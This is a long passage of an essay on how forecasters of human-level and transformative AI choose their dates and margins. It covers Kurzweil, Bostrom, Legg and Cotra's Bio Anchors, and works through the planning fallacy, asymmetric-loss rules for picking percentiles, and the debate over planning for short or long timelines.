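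Kurzweil has used the same arrival date for decades. The author's biography in Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* traces his forecast of human-level machine intelligence by 2029 to his books of 1999 and 2005. In the 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he expected supercomputers to match the brain in about 2010 and a $1,000 computer to match it in about 2020. (The 2023 date that Yudkowsky attributes to him comes from an essay Kurzweil published in 2001.)

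Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, gave almost the same hardware dates: supercomputers by the end of that decade and machines the size of a personal computer by the end of the next. He expected working software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and a computer that could pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. A machine passes if a judge who holds typed conversations with it and with a person cannot tell which is which.

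He therefore left nine years between the cheap computer and human-level intelligence, or nineteen if counting from a supercomputer. In 2005 he split the nine years into about five for finishing the software and four for getting a machine to pass the test.

Kurzweil expected the software to come from studying the brain. In an interview about the 1999 book for The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, he predicted that by 2029 people would be able to scan someone's brain in full relevant detail and re-create its processes in a computer, and that this would be routine by 2040. In 2005 he reported that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year and that researchers had good models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He wrote that they would understand all the regions in detail within two decades.

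It is hard to derive the two decades from the yearly doubling in scanning resolution. Suppose the brain has 300 regions and researchers had modelled 24 of them by 2005, so that they needed fewer than four doublings to finish. If the number of models had doubled every year, as the resolution did, they would have finished by 2009. Taking two decades implies a doubling about every five and a half years. There may be good reasons for the slower rate, since the remaining regions could be harder to model and a useful model takes more than a sharp scan, but in that case the scanning trend doesn't determine the date.

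AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction of the book's argument, makes a similar criticism. Kurzweil argues that understanding of the brain is growing exponentially, but he never measures that growth in years or compares it with hardware growth, so a reader cannot tell whether the software would be ready on time. In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), Kurzweil presented hardware as a matter of following the semiconductor industry's projections and said the controversy was now about algorithms.

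Kurzweil chose his other famous date, 2045, using a round factor instead of a round number of years. This is his date for the Singularity, when machine intelligence transforms human life beyond recognition. According to AI Impacts, he expected that by the early 2030s the world would be producing about as much new computing power each year as all living human brains have. He thought this would not be profound enough, so he chose the mid-2040s, when he expected yearly production to be a billion times greater. AI Impacts could not see why the change should need a factor of a billion, though it thought the figure might work as an upper bound. A factor that large gives a date by which something disruptive should already have happened, which may be much later than the most likely date.

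Bostrom was more open about guessing. In his 1998 paper he estimated that matching the brain takes between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. The best supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024, depending on whether computing power doubled every twelve or eighteen months. AI researchers might wait up to ten years longer, because such machines were expensive and went to other users first. The US government, for example, had ordered a $94 million computer for work on its nuclear weapons.

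He allowed fifteen years for the software, which he called "a wild guess." By then, he thought, neuroscientists might know enough about how the brain learns, and how it is wired at birth, for programmers to apply the same principles. He did not think this would require understanding the whole brain. In support, he pointed out that computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier, and that researchers were about to get much better instruments.

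His fifteen years started in 1997, not on the hardware date. The research and the hardware would progress at the same time, so he had no reason to add one to the other:

arrival date = the later of (hardware date + wait for access) and (software date)

If the hardware is ready in 2004 and the software in 2012, the forecast date is 2012, because the software comes later. Hardware in 2024 and a ten-year wait for access would move the date to 2034. Bostrom did not explain how he arrived at his headline period, the first third of the century, but 2034 is close to the end of it. Adding fifteen years to his hardware dates would have given 2019 to 2039, before allowing for access.

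If hardware and software are developed in parallel, uncertainty about when each will be ready is alone a reason to expect some delay. Suppose each is equally likely to be ready in 2015 or 2025, independently of the other, so each has an average date of 2020. AI needs both, and the chance that both are ready in 2015 is only one in four. Otherwise AI arrives in 2025, so its average arrival date is 2022 or 2023. A forecaster can therefore justify adding two or three years even if neither estimate is too optimistic.

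Bostrom also saw that the hardware date could depend on the software. His lower figure of 10¹⁴ relies on Moravec's shortcut of treating a thousand neurons as a group. If programmers can learn that shortcut only by building a whole artificial brain, the first such brain will need the more powerful hardware, and the dates of 2004 to 2008 are no use for predicting when it will arrive.

In a postscript of March 2008, Bostrom explained that he had meant only to outline "the case for" superintelligence arriving in the first third of the century, the period given in his abstract. All things considered, he gave it less than a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2033, so his median date was later than that period. Readers could easily have mistaken the period for his best estimate.

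An open guess can draw on an expert's feel for the field's difficulties that she cannot put into a formula, and anyone who disagrees with Bostrom's fifteen years can substitute another number and get a new date. But a guess can reflect what sounds reasonable more than what the guesser knows. Muehlhauser suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to place it ten to fifty years away. Less than ten seems too soon when nobody can see how to build it, and more than fifty seems overconfident unless they can name an obstacle. Bostrom's fifteen years for software fall inside that range, as do the thirty years between Kurzweil's 1999 book and 2029.

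Muehlhauser described one way to give the guess more structure. A forecaster lists what present systems lack, such as long-term memory or the ability to plan at several levels, and estimates the shortest time in which researchers could supply everything on the list. He used this reasoning in 2016 to predict confidently that human-level AI would not arrive within ten years, but he admitted he had seen nobody do this with much more than gut feeling. The method also gives only an earliest date, because the list may be missing something.

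### Legg's distribution

Legg did not state a margin. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he predicted that the fastest supercomputers would perform about 10¹⁸ floating-point operations per second (FLOPS) by 2020, and expected 10²⁰ before 2030. A desktop computer with two good graphics cards could already perform about 10¹³ FLOPS, which was Moravec's 1988 figure for the brain.

Legg then considered the algorithms. The brain learns partly by reinforcement, repeating what has brought rewards, and specialists told him they would understand how it does this within ten years. He expected the cortex, the brain's outer layer, to be much harder to understand, and doubted that neuroscientists studying it would help AI much for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning researchers would invent something to perform the cortex's function within ten years.

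Legg had given a talk in London a few weeks earlier, on Halloween. Wood's (2009) account of it, *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, lists what Legg assumed for the early 2020s: desktop computers capable of 10¹⁵ FLOPS, powerful learning algorithms, and a fairly good understanding of reinforcement learning in the brain. In his scenario, many groups would then be building brain-like systems, and the most promising would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops.

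We can only infer a margin in Legg's forecast from these dates. His most likely year for human-level AI was 2025, five years after the supercomputer milestone, and his mean was 2028, eight years after it. But he gave no figure for the brain's computing power in the post, so 2020 is not really his hardware date. He also thought computing power was already unlikely to be the obstacle, which would make the gap about fifteen years. He had been predicting 2025 for ten years, so he cannot have worked it out from a graph he drew in 2009.

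That year he tried to be more systematic by writing down how likely he thought each date was. He said his mean was later than 2025 because of the probability he gave to the years between 2030 and 2040. His "90% credibility region", the range he was 90 per cent sure contained the date, was 2018 to 2036.

On the last day of 2011 he left the forecast unchanged and specified its shape as a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, assuming nothing "crazy" happened, such as a nuclear war. He also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned rather than programmed in.

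In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows the familiar bell curve. The waiting time itself can never be negative, and it has a long late tail. Two numbers fix the curve: μ, the average of the logarithm, and σ, its spread. Counting from 2010, Legg's mode is 15 years away and his mean is 18, which is enough to find both:

mode: e^(μ − σ²) = 15

mean: e^(μ + σ²/2) = 18

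Dividing the mean by the mode gives e^(1.5σ²) = 1.2, so σ is about 0.35 and μ about 2.83. The median is e^μ, or 16.9 years, which falls at about the start of 2027. The 5th percentile, e^(μ − 1.645σ), falls in mid-2019, and the 95th, e^(μ + 1.645σ), falls in early 2040. Counting from 2012, when he confirmed the forecast, gives almost the same median.

Those percentiles run from 2019 to 2040, whereas the 90 per cent region he stated runs from 2018 to 2036. He probably chose his range differently. The 5th and 95th percentiles leave out 5 per cent of the probability at each end. He may instead have taken the shortest range that contains 90 per cent, which on a lopsided curve leaves out more of the late tail. For the fitted curve, that range runs from 2018 to 2037, within about a year of his. If so, he thought a date after 2036 was far more likely than one before 2018. The fitted curve puts those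 chances at about 11 per cent and less than 2 per cent.

His other answers from about that time fit less well. In an interview, he gave human-level machine intelligence a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. The fitted curve reaches 90 per cent in 2036, fourteen years earlier. Both forecasts exclude wars and similar disasters, so these cannot explain the difference. He may have been less sure about the late dates than the curve suggests.

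Shulman questioned the width of the region as soon as Legg published it. He commented that many people with similar knowledge expected very different dates, so Legg needed a good explanation for the disagreement before he could put 90 per cent on a region of eighteen years. Legg replied that few people followed both theoretical neuroscience and the growth of computing power, and that the ones he had asked roughly agreed with him, though he conceded that they were quite likely a biased sample. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, who disagreed strongly. Legg hoped Tenenbaum was right, but did not expect cognitive science to contribute much to AI.

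Shulman had the stronger argument. Legg had a reason to trust his own approach, but it wasn't strong enough to justify giving everyone who expected something else a combined 10 per cent chance of being right.

A distribution still has a clear advantage over a date with years added to it, because a reader can find the most likely year, the year by which the chance is even, or a cautious early date on the same curve. The three years between Legg's mode and mean come from the shape of his curve, and he did not add them as a margin. But someone has to choose that shape, and may rely on the same gut feeling as someone who adds a round number of years.

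### Correcting for past overruns

A forecaster can instead base the margin on how wrong similar estimates have been. Bostrom decided that AI's failure to meet expectations in the 1970s and 1980s should not count against his forecast, because he accepted Moravec's view that a lack of computing power had held researchers back. That may be right, but almost anyone whose project is late can explain why the next one will be different, so having an explanation is not enough reason to ignore past errors.

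People underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when they know that similar tasks took longer. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross published the best-known experiments in 1994. They asked 37 psychology students when they expected to finish their honours theses. The average prediction was 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it possibly could. The students took 55 days on average, and only about 30 per cent finished by the date they had predicted. In another experiment, the optimism disappeared when students had to connect their past experience to the task in front of them.

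Douglas Hofstadter had made the same observation as a joke in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). Hofstadter's law holds that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. One of his examples was computer chess. People had predicted that a program would be world champion within ten years, but ten years later they thought it was still more than ten years away. The law doesn't help in choosing a margin, because it implies that forecasts are too early without specifying by how much, and no margin would be long enough if it were literally true.

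Reference-class forecasting is a method for choosing how many years to add. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who named the planning fallacy in 1979, proposed the idea, and the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned it into a practical procedure. A planner collects a group of similar finished projects, works out how far each overran its estimate, and uses the spread of those overruns to adjust the estimate for the new project.

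In 2004 Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI did this for the UK's Department for Transport. For a rail project, they recommended adding 40 per cent to the estimated cost for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57 per cent for an 80 per cent chance. The first 40 points correct for bias, because past estimates had been too low by about that much. The other 17 are a safety margin for a funder who especially dislikes overruns.

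The UK Treasury publishes similar "optimism bias" uplifts for public projects, including some for time. They come from a 2002 review of 50 large projects by the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald. The guidance recommends adding up to 4 per cent to the planned duration of a standard building project and up to 54 per cent for a project to develop new equipment. Planners start from the maximum for their type of project and reduce it as they show they have dealt with the causes of past delays.

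A percentage margin moves an AI forecast by a different amount depending on when the forecast is made, even if the predicted date stays the same. Developing new equipment sounds like the kind of project closest to building an AI, and its margin is 54 per cent. Kurzweil's date of 2029 was thirty years away in 1999, so adding 54 per cent moves it to 2045. In 2005 it was twenty-four years away, so adding 54 per cent moves it to 2042. Planners don't have this problem with a construction project, because the percentage applies to a planned duration with an agreed starting date, whereas an AI forecast has only the date on which somebody made it.

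The projects behind these corrections also consisted of work that people already knew how to do. The students knew what a thesis involved, and the engineers had laid track before. They could misjudge how long each step would take, but they had a fairly complete list of steps. Nobody has such a list for human-level AI, so most of the delay could come from steps nobody has thought of, or the work could take fewer steps than expected.

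Even the direction of the correction is doubtful. Buehler and his colleagues found that people were too optimistic about their own tasks but not about other people's. This bias may therefore affect a researcher predicting when her own laboratory will finish a system, but not someone outside the field predicting what thousands of researchers will achieve.

The number of years added also depends on which past projects the forecaster uses for comparison. A forecaster who picks nuclear fusion will add decades, while one who picks a technology that arrived sooner than most people expected will subtract years. For rail projects, Flyvbjerg could compare a new line with dozens of similar finished ones. For human-level AI, a forecaster will probably choose projects based on how hard she already thinks the problem is, so the correction will mostly reflect that opinion.

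### Questions to ask about a margin

Suppose a forecaster predicts that computers will match the brain in 2030 and that human-level AI will follow ten years later. Asking her a few questions would show whether she has a basis for the ten years.

- **Ten years after which computer?** If 2030 is the date for a $1,000 machine, a well-funded laboratory could have had equivalent hardware many years earlier, and some of the ten years may already have passed.
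- **What work will fill the time, and why can't it start now?** If researchers are already doing it, she should compare the two finishing dates and take the later one.
- **What would make it five years, or twenty?** She might name a problem whose solution would shorten the wait. If no discovery could change the number, it is probably not an estimate of remaining work.
- **Has she allowed for the same risk somewhere else?** She may have chosen a high figure for the brain because she was worried about the software. Adding ten years for software then counts the worry twice.
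- **Which past projects did she use, if any?** She should be able to say how many there were, how she chose them, and from what date she measured each delay.
- **What chance does she give AI of arriving by 2040?** If she says 50 per cent, 2040 is her median. If she says 90, she has added years to be on the safe side, and her best estimate is earlier.

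## Why a later date is not always the safe one

Whether a later forecast is safer depends on what the forecaster stands to lose, and people who add years as a precaution often forget this. A company that promises a human-level machine for 2040 can sell it in 2036 without upsetting its customers, but a government that has timed its laws and emergency plans for 2040 will be four years late if the machine arrives in 2036.

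The word "conservative" makes it easy to miss that a later date is not always safer. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) described how US agencies assessed cancer risk from chemicals. When unsure, the agencies made "conservative" assumptions, meaning ones that gave a high estimate of the danger. A "conservative" date for AI usually means a late one, which gives a low estimate of the danger over the next few years.

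### What an engineer means by caution

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) uses a toll bridge to explain the difference between two kinds of caution. Someone forecasting the bridge's income is cautious if she assumes that half as many people as expected will use it, while the engineer is cautious if he assumes ten times as many, most of them driving fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky thought that people designing a "Friendly" AI, one that helps people and does not harm them, should be cautious in the engineer's way.

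He contrasted the assumptions of a cautious futurist with those of a cautious designer. The futurist assumes that an AI will take months or years to surpass people once it starts improving itself, and that someone can switch it off if the first version goes wrong. The designer assumes that it will take weeks or hours, and that the first version must contain no unrecoverable mistakes.

Yudkowsky was writing about how fast an AI might gain power once it could improve itself, and about what might go wrong with its hardware or its programmers. None of the assumptions on his list concerns the arrival date. His reasoning extends to dates, because anyone who must be ready before AI arrives shares the engineer's problem, but the comparison with a bridge is weaker there. As Yudkowsky pointed out, a minivan can cross a bridge designed for tanks, but preparing for early arrival does not always cover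 late arrival. A government that expects AI in two years has little reason to pay for doctorates in AI safety, and will regret not funding them if AI takes twenty years.

Yudkowsky also wanted planners to consider the stakes as well as the probabilities. Strict arithmetic would give a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI that could affect billions of lives as much weight as the certainty of one that controls traffic for a few million people. He did not fully accept this arithmetic, but he thought it pointed in the right direction. He also warned that designers can make their assumptions so cautious that the problem becomes impossible to solve. For dates, the equivalent would be assuming that AI will arrive tomorrow.

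### Turchin's case for planning by the earliest dates

Alexey Turchin, who studies catastrophic risks, objected in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* (2021) that AI safety researchers often take the median forecast as their reference point. People responsible for a bridge need to know the earliest time it might collapse, not the average time. If researchers finish their safety work at the median date, there is a 50% chance that AI will arrive before they are ready.

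He therefore recommended planning around the early end of the distribution, and he estimated that "Dangerous AI" had a 10 per cent chance of arriving before 2030. That category is broader than human-level machine intelligence and includes, for example, an AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction.

Turchin was inconsistent about how early a date to plan for. His abstract uses the date by which AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving, but the body of the paper sets the highest acceptable chance at 5 per cent. He applied the 5 per cent threshold to Grace's survey of AI researchers, in which the chance of AGI rose by about 1.25 percentage points a year, and got 2022. In his 2021 update he conceded that some of the earliest predictions, for 2021 and 2022, had clearly been wrong, and added that the earliest time was never a prediction. He was right, because a 5 per cent chance that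 AGI arrives by a given date leaves a 95 per cent chance that it doesn't.

Turchin's choice of 5 per cent is harder to defend. He compared it with the risk of full-scale nuclear war, which he put at around 1 per cent a year, but he did not derive it from the consequences of being early or late. He also considered a much stricter standard from the physicist Adrian Kent, who had argued that even the smallest risk of a global catastrophe is unacceptable. On the survey's figures, the chance of AGI arriving the next day was about 0.003 per cent, already too high by Kent's standard. Turchin replied that nobody could do much about a risk so near, and that rushed action, such as a hasty attempt to ban AI, would probably fail and damage slower work on safety. So the right threshold depends on the drawbacks of early preparation and how much harm it prevents.

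### Calculating how early to be ready

Suppose a planner must choose a date d by which her precautions will be ready. For each year they are ready before AI arrives, she pays an amount a for staff and equipment not yet needed. For each year AI exists before they are ready, she suffers damage worth b. F(d) is the probability that AI arrives by date d.

She can find the best date by asking whether to wait a little longer. With probability 1 − F(d), AI has not arrived by d, and another year's delay saves her a. With probability F(d), it has arrived, and another year's delay costs her b. She should keep moving the date later until the expected saving equals the expected loss:

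a × (1 − F(d)) = b × F(d)

F(d) = a/(a + b)

If being a year late does nine times as much harm as being a year early, then b = 9a and F(d) is one in ten, so she should be ready by the 10th percentile of the forecast. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) traces this standard statistical result to textbooks of the 1960s. The median is the best date only when errors in the two directions do equal harm.

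The curve fitted earlier to Legg's forecast shows how much the costs matter.

| Cost of a year too late, compared with a year too early | Best percentile | Date on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| One-ninth | 90th | 2036 |
| One-third | 75th | 2031 |
| The same | 50th | 2027 |
| Three times | 25th | 2023 |
| Nine times | 10th | 2021 |

With b = 9a, the safety margin is minus six years. Planning for 2021 has an expected loss of about 8.7a, mostly from waiting, while planning for 2027 has an expected loss of about 20a, mostly from cases in which AI arrives before then. The top row of the table describes an investor who must repay a loan out of revenue from AI. If a late arrival costs him nine times as much per year as an early one, he should choose a repayment date of 2036, fifteen years after the planner's date.

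Turchin's thresholds also imply how much worse it is to be late than early. Planning by the 10th percentile is right if being late is nine times as bad as being early, and planning by the 5th if it is nineteen times as bad. Someone who thinks that unprepared people would all die might put the ratio far higher. On the fitted curve, though, even a ratio of 99 moves the date only to mid-2017, about three years earlier than a ratio of nine.

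The rule assumes that damage grows steadily with each year of lateness, but some disasters happen all at once. If AI arriving before the planner is ready causes a single loss L, however late she is, she should be ready when the chance of AI arriving in the coming year, given that it has not already arrived, reaches a/L. If L is twenty times a, the yearly cost of waiting, that chance is 5 per cent, and the fitted curve again gives a date of about 2021.

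A weakness of both versions is that they use the early end of the distribution, which forecasters know least about. Legg, in the interview mentioned earlier, gave human-level machine intelligence a 10 per cent chance by 2018, three years before the fitted curve reaches that level. The planner also has to estimate a and b, which differ between precautions. A written plan for shutting down a dangerous system costs little to keep, so she should have it very early. A large inspection agency is expensive to run while it has nothing to inspect, so it can reasonably come later.

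### Moving a forecast and widening it

A guess about how hard the software will be can be too high or too low, just like an estimate of the brain's computing power. A forecaster who knows little about this should therefore widen her forecast, giving more probability to both early and late dates. She should move the whole forecast later only if she has evidence that it was too early.

The table shows both changes to the fitted curve. In the second row, every date is five years later. In the third, the median is the same but the spread is twice as large.

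| Forecast | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted curve | 2021 | 2027 | 2036 |
| Moved five years later | 2026 | 2032 | 2041 |
| Spread doubled | 2017 | 2027 | 2051 |

A planner who uses the 10th percentile has five more years to prepare if the forecast moves later, but four fewer if it widens. An investor who uses the 90th percentile has to plan for a later date in both cases. The mistake may feel natural to people who think about AI as a product because, for them, more uncertainty does mean a later date.

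*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky's co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns against treating ignorance of the date as knowledge that AI is far away. It cites Metaculus, a forecasting website, where the community in 2021 expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049. A year later the community expected it in 2037, and the year after that in 2033. These are only forecasts, so they don't prove that the early dates were right. But someone who allowed for her ignorance in 2021 by adding years to 2049 would have ended up further from the community's next two forecasts.

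Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, recalls that forecasts of transformative AI moved sharply earlier at the start of 2025, after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models. In the second half of the year, they moved to later dates than before those models came out. Two large reversals in twelve months are a better reason to widen a forecast than to move it earlier or later.

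The philosopher Toby Ord argues for such wide forecasts in *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. His reason is that well-informed people disagree by decades, and a narrow forecast implies that nearly everyone who disagrees with it is wrong. This resembles Shulman's objection to Legg's eighteen-year range. Ord uses "transformative AI" to mean, roughly, AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it is 2038, and the middle 80 per cent of his distribution runs from three to a hundred years away.

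Ord argues that such a range is no excuse for doing nothing. He compares a minister who picks whichever date suits him to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside his town has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He argues that waiting for better information is no safer, because the uncertainty will probably last until AI is about to arrive, when only crude responses are possible.

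### Adding caution at every step

A forecaster can also add far more caution than she intends by adding a little at each step. Suppose researchers have to solve three problems in sequence. She expects each to take five years, with a standard deviation of two years, and the times are independent and normally distributed. She allows 6.7 years for each problem, which gives an 80 per cent chance of solving it in time, so her total is 20 years.

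She might think that she has an 80 per cent chance of being right about the total, but it is closer to 93. Independent delays partly cancel, just as independent errors in a hardware date do. The standard deviation of the total is 2 × √3, or about 3.5 years, while her margin is about 5 years. In standard deviations, her margin is

3 × 0.84 ÷ √3 = 1.46

which puts the total at about the 93rd percentile. The true 80th percentile is a little under 18 years. With ten such problems, the same method would take her past the 99th.

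Delays with a common cause, such as a long chip shortage, would be less likely to cancel out. If all three problems always ran late together by the same amount, her total would be at the 80th percentile. Real delays are probably only partly linked. But anyone who used her 20 years as the deadline for safety work would have roughly a nine-in-ten chance of being too late.

The effect is stronger when the cautious figures multiply. Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that if an assessor doubles each of five independent factors for safety, their product is 32 times too high. A forecaster who did this when estimating the brain's computing power would push the date back by five doublings of hardware performance, or seven and a half years if each takes eighteen months. They also describe a real case in which decision analysts estimated the cancer risk from a dry-cleaning fluid using only two values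 for each of three factors, and the highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest.

### When people take the plan for the forecast

The margin in a forecast date is hard to see once someone quotes the date. Gneiting cites economists who noticed that people ask forecasters for their "best prediction" without saying what would make it best. Users of the forecast sometimes assume it is a mean, but a forecaster who worries more about one kind of error may have given a percentile instead.

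Suppose a forecaster who uses the fitted curve wants to avoid embarrassment, so she says "by 2036", her 90th percentile. A government mistakes 2036 for her median. To be cautious, it subtracts six years and gets ready by 2030. By her own estimate, there is about a two-in-three chance that AI arrives before then. Both were careful, but she moved the date later and the government moved it earlier, and neither knew about the other's margin.

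Publishing several percentiles avoids most of this. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) treats the whole distribution as the forecast, and the choice of any single number from it as a decision that depends on the consequences of error. On that view, the forecaster should publish the distribution and let the planner choose the number.

Nichols and Zeckhauser also wanted scientists to estimate risks and officials to decide what to do about them. They gave the example of fire insurance. Many people would pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1-in-1,000 chance of fire, although the expected loss is only $100. They pay extra because losing a house would be terrible, and they can do so without exaggerating the chance of a fire.

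Keeping the margin out of the estimate also makes risks easier to compare. In another of their examples, chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B then appears two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator who acts on the figures controls the wrong chemical. A government dividing its budget between AI and pandemics could make the same mistake if one set of experts supplied medians and the other worst cases.

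### The costs of being early

An early readiness date also has drawbacks, starting with the expense. A planner who follows the rule with b = 9a should expect to be ready too early nine times out of ten. On the fitted curve, she would wait seven years on average. Legislators who have to renew her budget each year may not keep funding her for that long.

False alarms also damage credibility. Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that officials who learn that assessors always exaggerate will start to discount what they say, and may then rely on cruder considerations such as short-term political pressure. Ord fears something similar for AI. He thinks most people treat a named year as the moment when they may start complaining that the event hasn't happened, even if academics hope they will take it as a median. He expects *AI 2027* to suffer from this, because many journalists reported its illustrative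 scenario as a firm prediction. This is mainly an argument about what to publish, since a government can prepare for an early date without announcing that it expects AI then.

An early date can even make matters worse, because it might encourage governments to pursue AI. Reviewers of the first version of Turchin's paper advised him to remove the specific dates for this reason. He restored them in 2021, reasoning that governments had already committed themselves to AI.

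Early measures may also fail to suit the AI that arrives. Ord observes that the large language models behind today's leading systems, and the transformer design they use, did not exist nine years before he wrote. Detailed safety rules written then would have covered different machines. This lowers the value of being ready early, so a planner should include the cost of rebuilding her precautions in a. The problem is smallest for preparations that do not depend on the AI's design, such as trained staff or the legal power to inspect laboratories.

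Finally, a later date is correct when similar forecasts have a measured bias towards early dates. If they have been five years too early on average, the planner should move the whole distribution five years later before she applies the rule. On the fitted curve, that moves her readiness date from 2021 to 2026, which is still six years before the corrected median. She needs both the bias correction, which moves the date later, and the safety margin, which moves it earlier.

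### Whether to plan for a short or a long wait

In 2025 and 2026, people working on AI safety argued about how much to favour early dates. Few of them chose a single deadline. They were deciding how to divide money and careers among possible dates, so they also had to consider how much good their work would do if human-level AI arrived on each one.

Ord recommends hedging, which here means giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He thinks governments and universities should do much more of this. But he suspects that AI safety specialists may already be going beyond hedging and betting on early arrival, and so doing less of the work that takes longer to produce results.

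His example is a book that needs five years to have its effect. He thinks transformative AI has about a 20 per cent chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. If it was much better than his other options before this reduction, it probably still is. The calculation assumes that a book that comes too late is worthless, which may undervalue slow work. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 post, argues that even unfinished theory can help, because researchers could use it to direct AI systems that take over the work.

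Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045. "Leverage" is how much good a given effort does if a particular date turns out to be right. An early date raises leverage because fewer people will have worked on the problem and the risk of AI taking over is higher. A late date gives people more time to learn and build up resources. MacAskill and Taylor report that the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. At that rate, it would be two to six times as large after eight more years.

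They also estimate that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50 per cent more if automation came in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because sudden early progress could leave a few people with extreme power. At the higher figure, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would need to cut it by more than 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. They think researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately may well manage this, but donors probably cannot, because new projects can only absorb money so fast. They conclude that work to prevent a takeover has the most leverage if automation is two to ten years away, and that work to improve the future in other ways has the most leverage if automation is more than ten years away. They call this a rough note, and the percentages depend on guesses about world politics that few people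 could check.

A post by tlevin in Multiplier reaches a conclusion more favourable to early dates. In its example, someone is deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make her 40 per cent more effective each year until the end of 2036. If she treats a median date of 2033 as a deadline, five years of work with the degree, at 1.4 times the effect, would achieve exactly as much as seven years without it.

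The post then replaces the deadline with a distribution over when the most important decisions about AI will happen. Using rough weights from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, it puts 15 per cent of the importance before 2029, 45 per cent between 2029 and 2036, and 40 per cent later, when the degree no longer matters. Without the degree, she gets 15 + 45, or 60 points. With it, she gets 45 × 1.4, or 63, so the degree is the better choice. But tlevin thinks her work would do three times as much good before 2029, when fewer people are working on the problem and it is easier to see what needs doing. That raises the first 15 points to 45 and her total without the degree to 90, so she should start work at once.

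The factor of three comes from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and tlevin admits the factor may be completely wrong. But on these weights, the degree is the worse choice if work before 2029 is worth more than 1.2 times as much as work in the following years. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on whether early work has a sizeable advantage, not on its exact size.

The date a person should plan for may also depend on their role. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* suggests that staff at leading AI companies and people in key government posts should concentrate on very early arrival, and high-school students on later dates, even if they all give AI the same chance of arriving in any given year.

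## When the margin is hidden inside a model

A planner who starts from published percentiles can still inherit a margin without knowing it, because the forecaster may have built it into one of the inputs. For example, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, known as Bio Anchors, comes with a computer model. One of the model's main inputs is a measured rate of progress that Cotra slowed down using her own judgement.

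In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post that released the report, Cotra described her estimates as "very much in flux" and said that many inputs were not well pinned down. She also asked readers not to share the main graphs in isolation. Because she had explained her choices, others could later work out how much each one mattered.

### How Cotra calculated her dates

Cotra forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. She treated computing power as a key bottleneck, according to a guide to her report by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. She asked when somebody could afford to train a mind like ours, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil had asked when a computer could run one.

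She first asked how much computation training would take with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she made six estimates from comparisons with biology. The lowest starts from the computation a human brain performs while growing up, and the highest from the computation in all animals' brains over the course of evolution. Another uses the size of the human genome. The other three assume a neural network of roughly the brain's size but differ in its horizon, which is how long the network has to act before it can learn whether it did well. A longer horizon means each training example takes more computation.

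| Comparison | Operations needed in 2020 (median) | Time for better algorithms to halve this | Largest reduction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brain growing up | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
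| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

These are totals for a whole training run, not operations per second. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³.

Each figure is the middle of a wide distribution. Cotra weighted the six distributions by how plausible she found them and combined them into one. Together they received 90 per cent of the weight. She kept the other 10 per cent for the possibility that all six were far too low, and none for the possibility that all six were far too high. This pushes the forecast slightly later, but readers can see it in the weights.

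Next she projected how much computation the largest training run could use in each year, by multiplying what a developer would spend by the number of operations a dollar would buy. She also assumed that better algorithms would lower the requirement over time. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the combined distribution that the largest run could cover by then. If that run could use 10³³ operations, and 30 per cent of the distribution has fallen below 10³³, the chance is 30 per cent.

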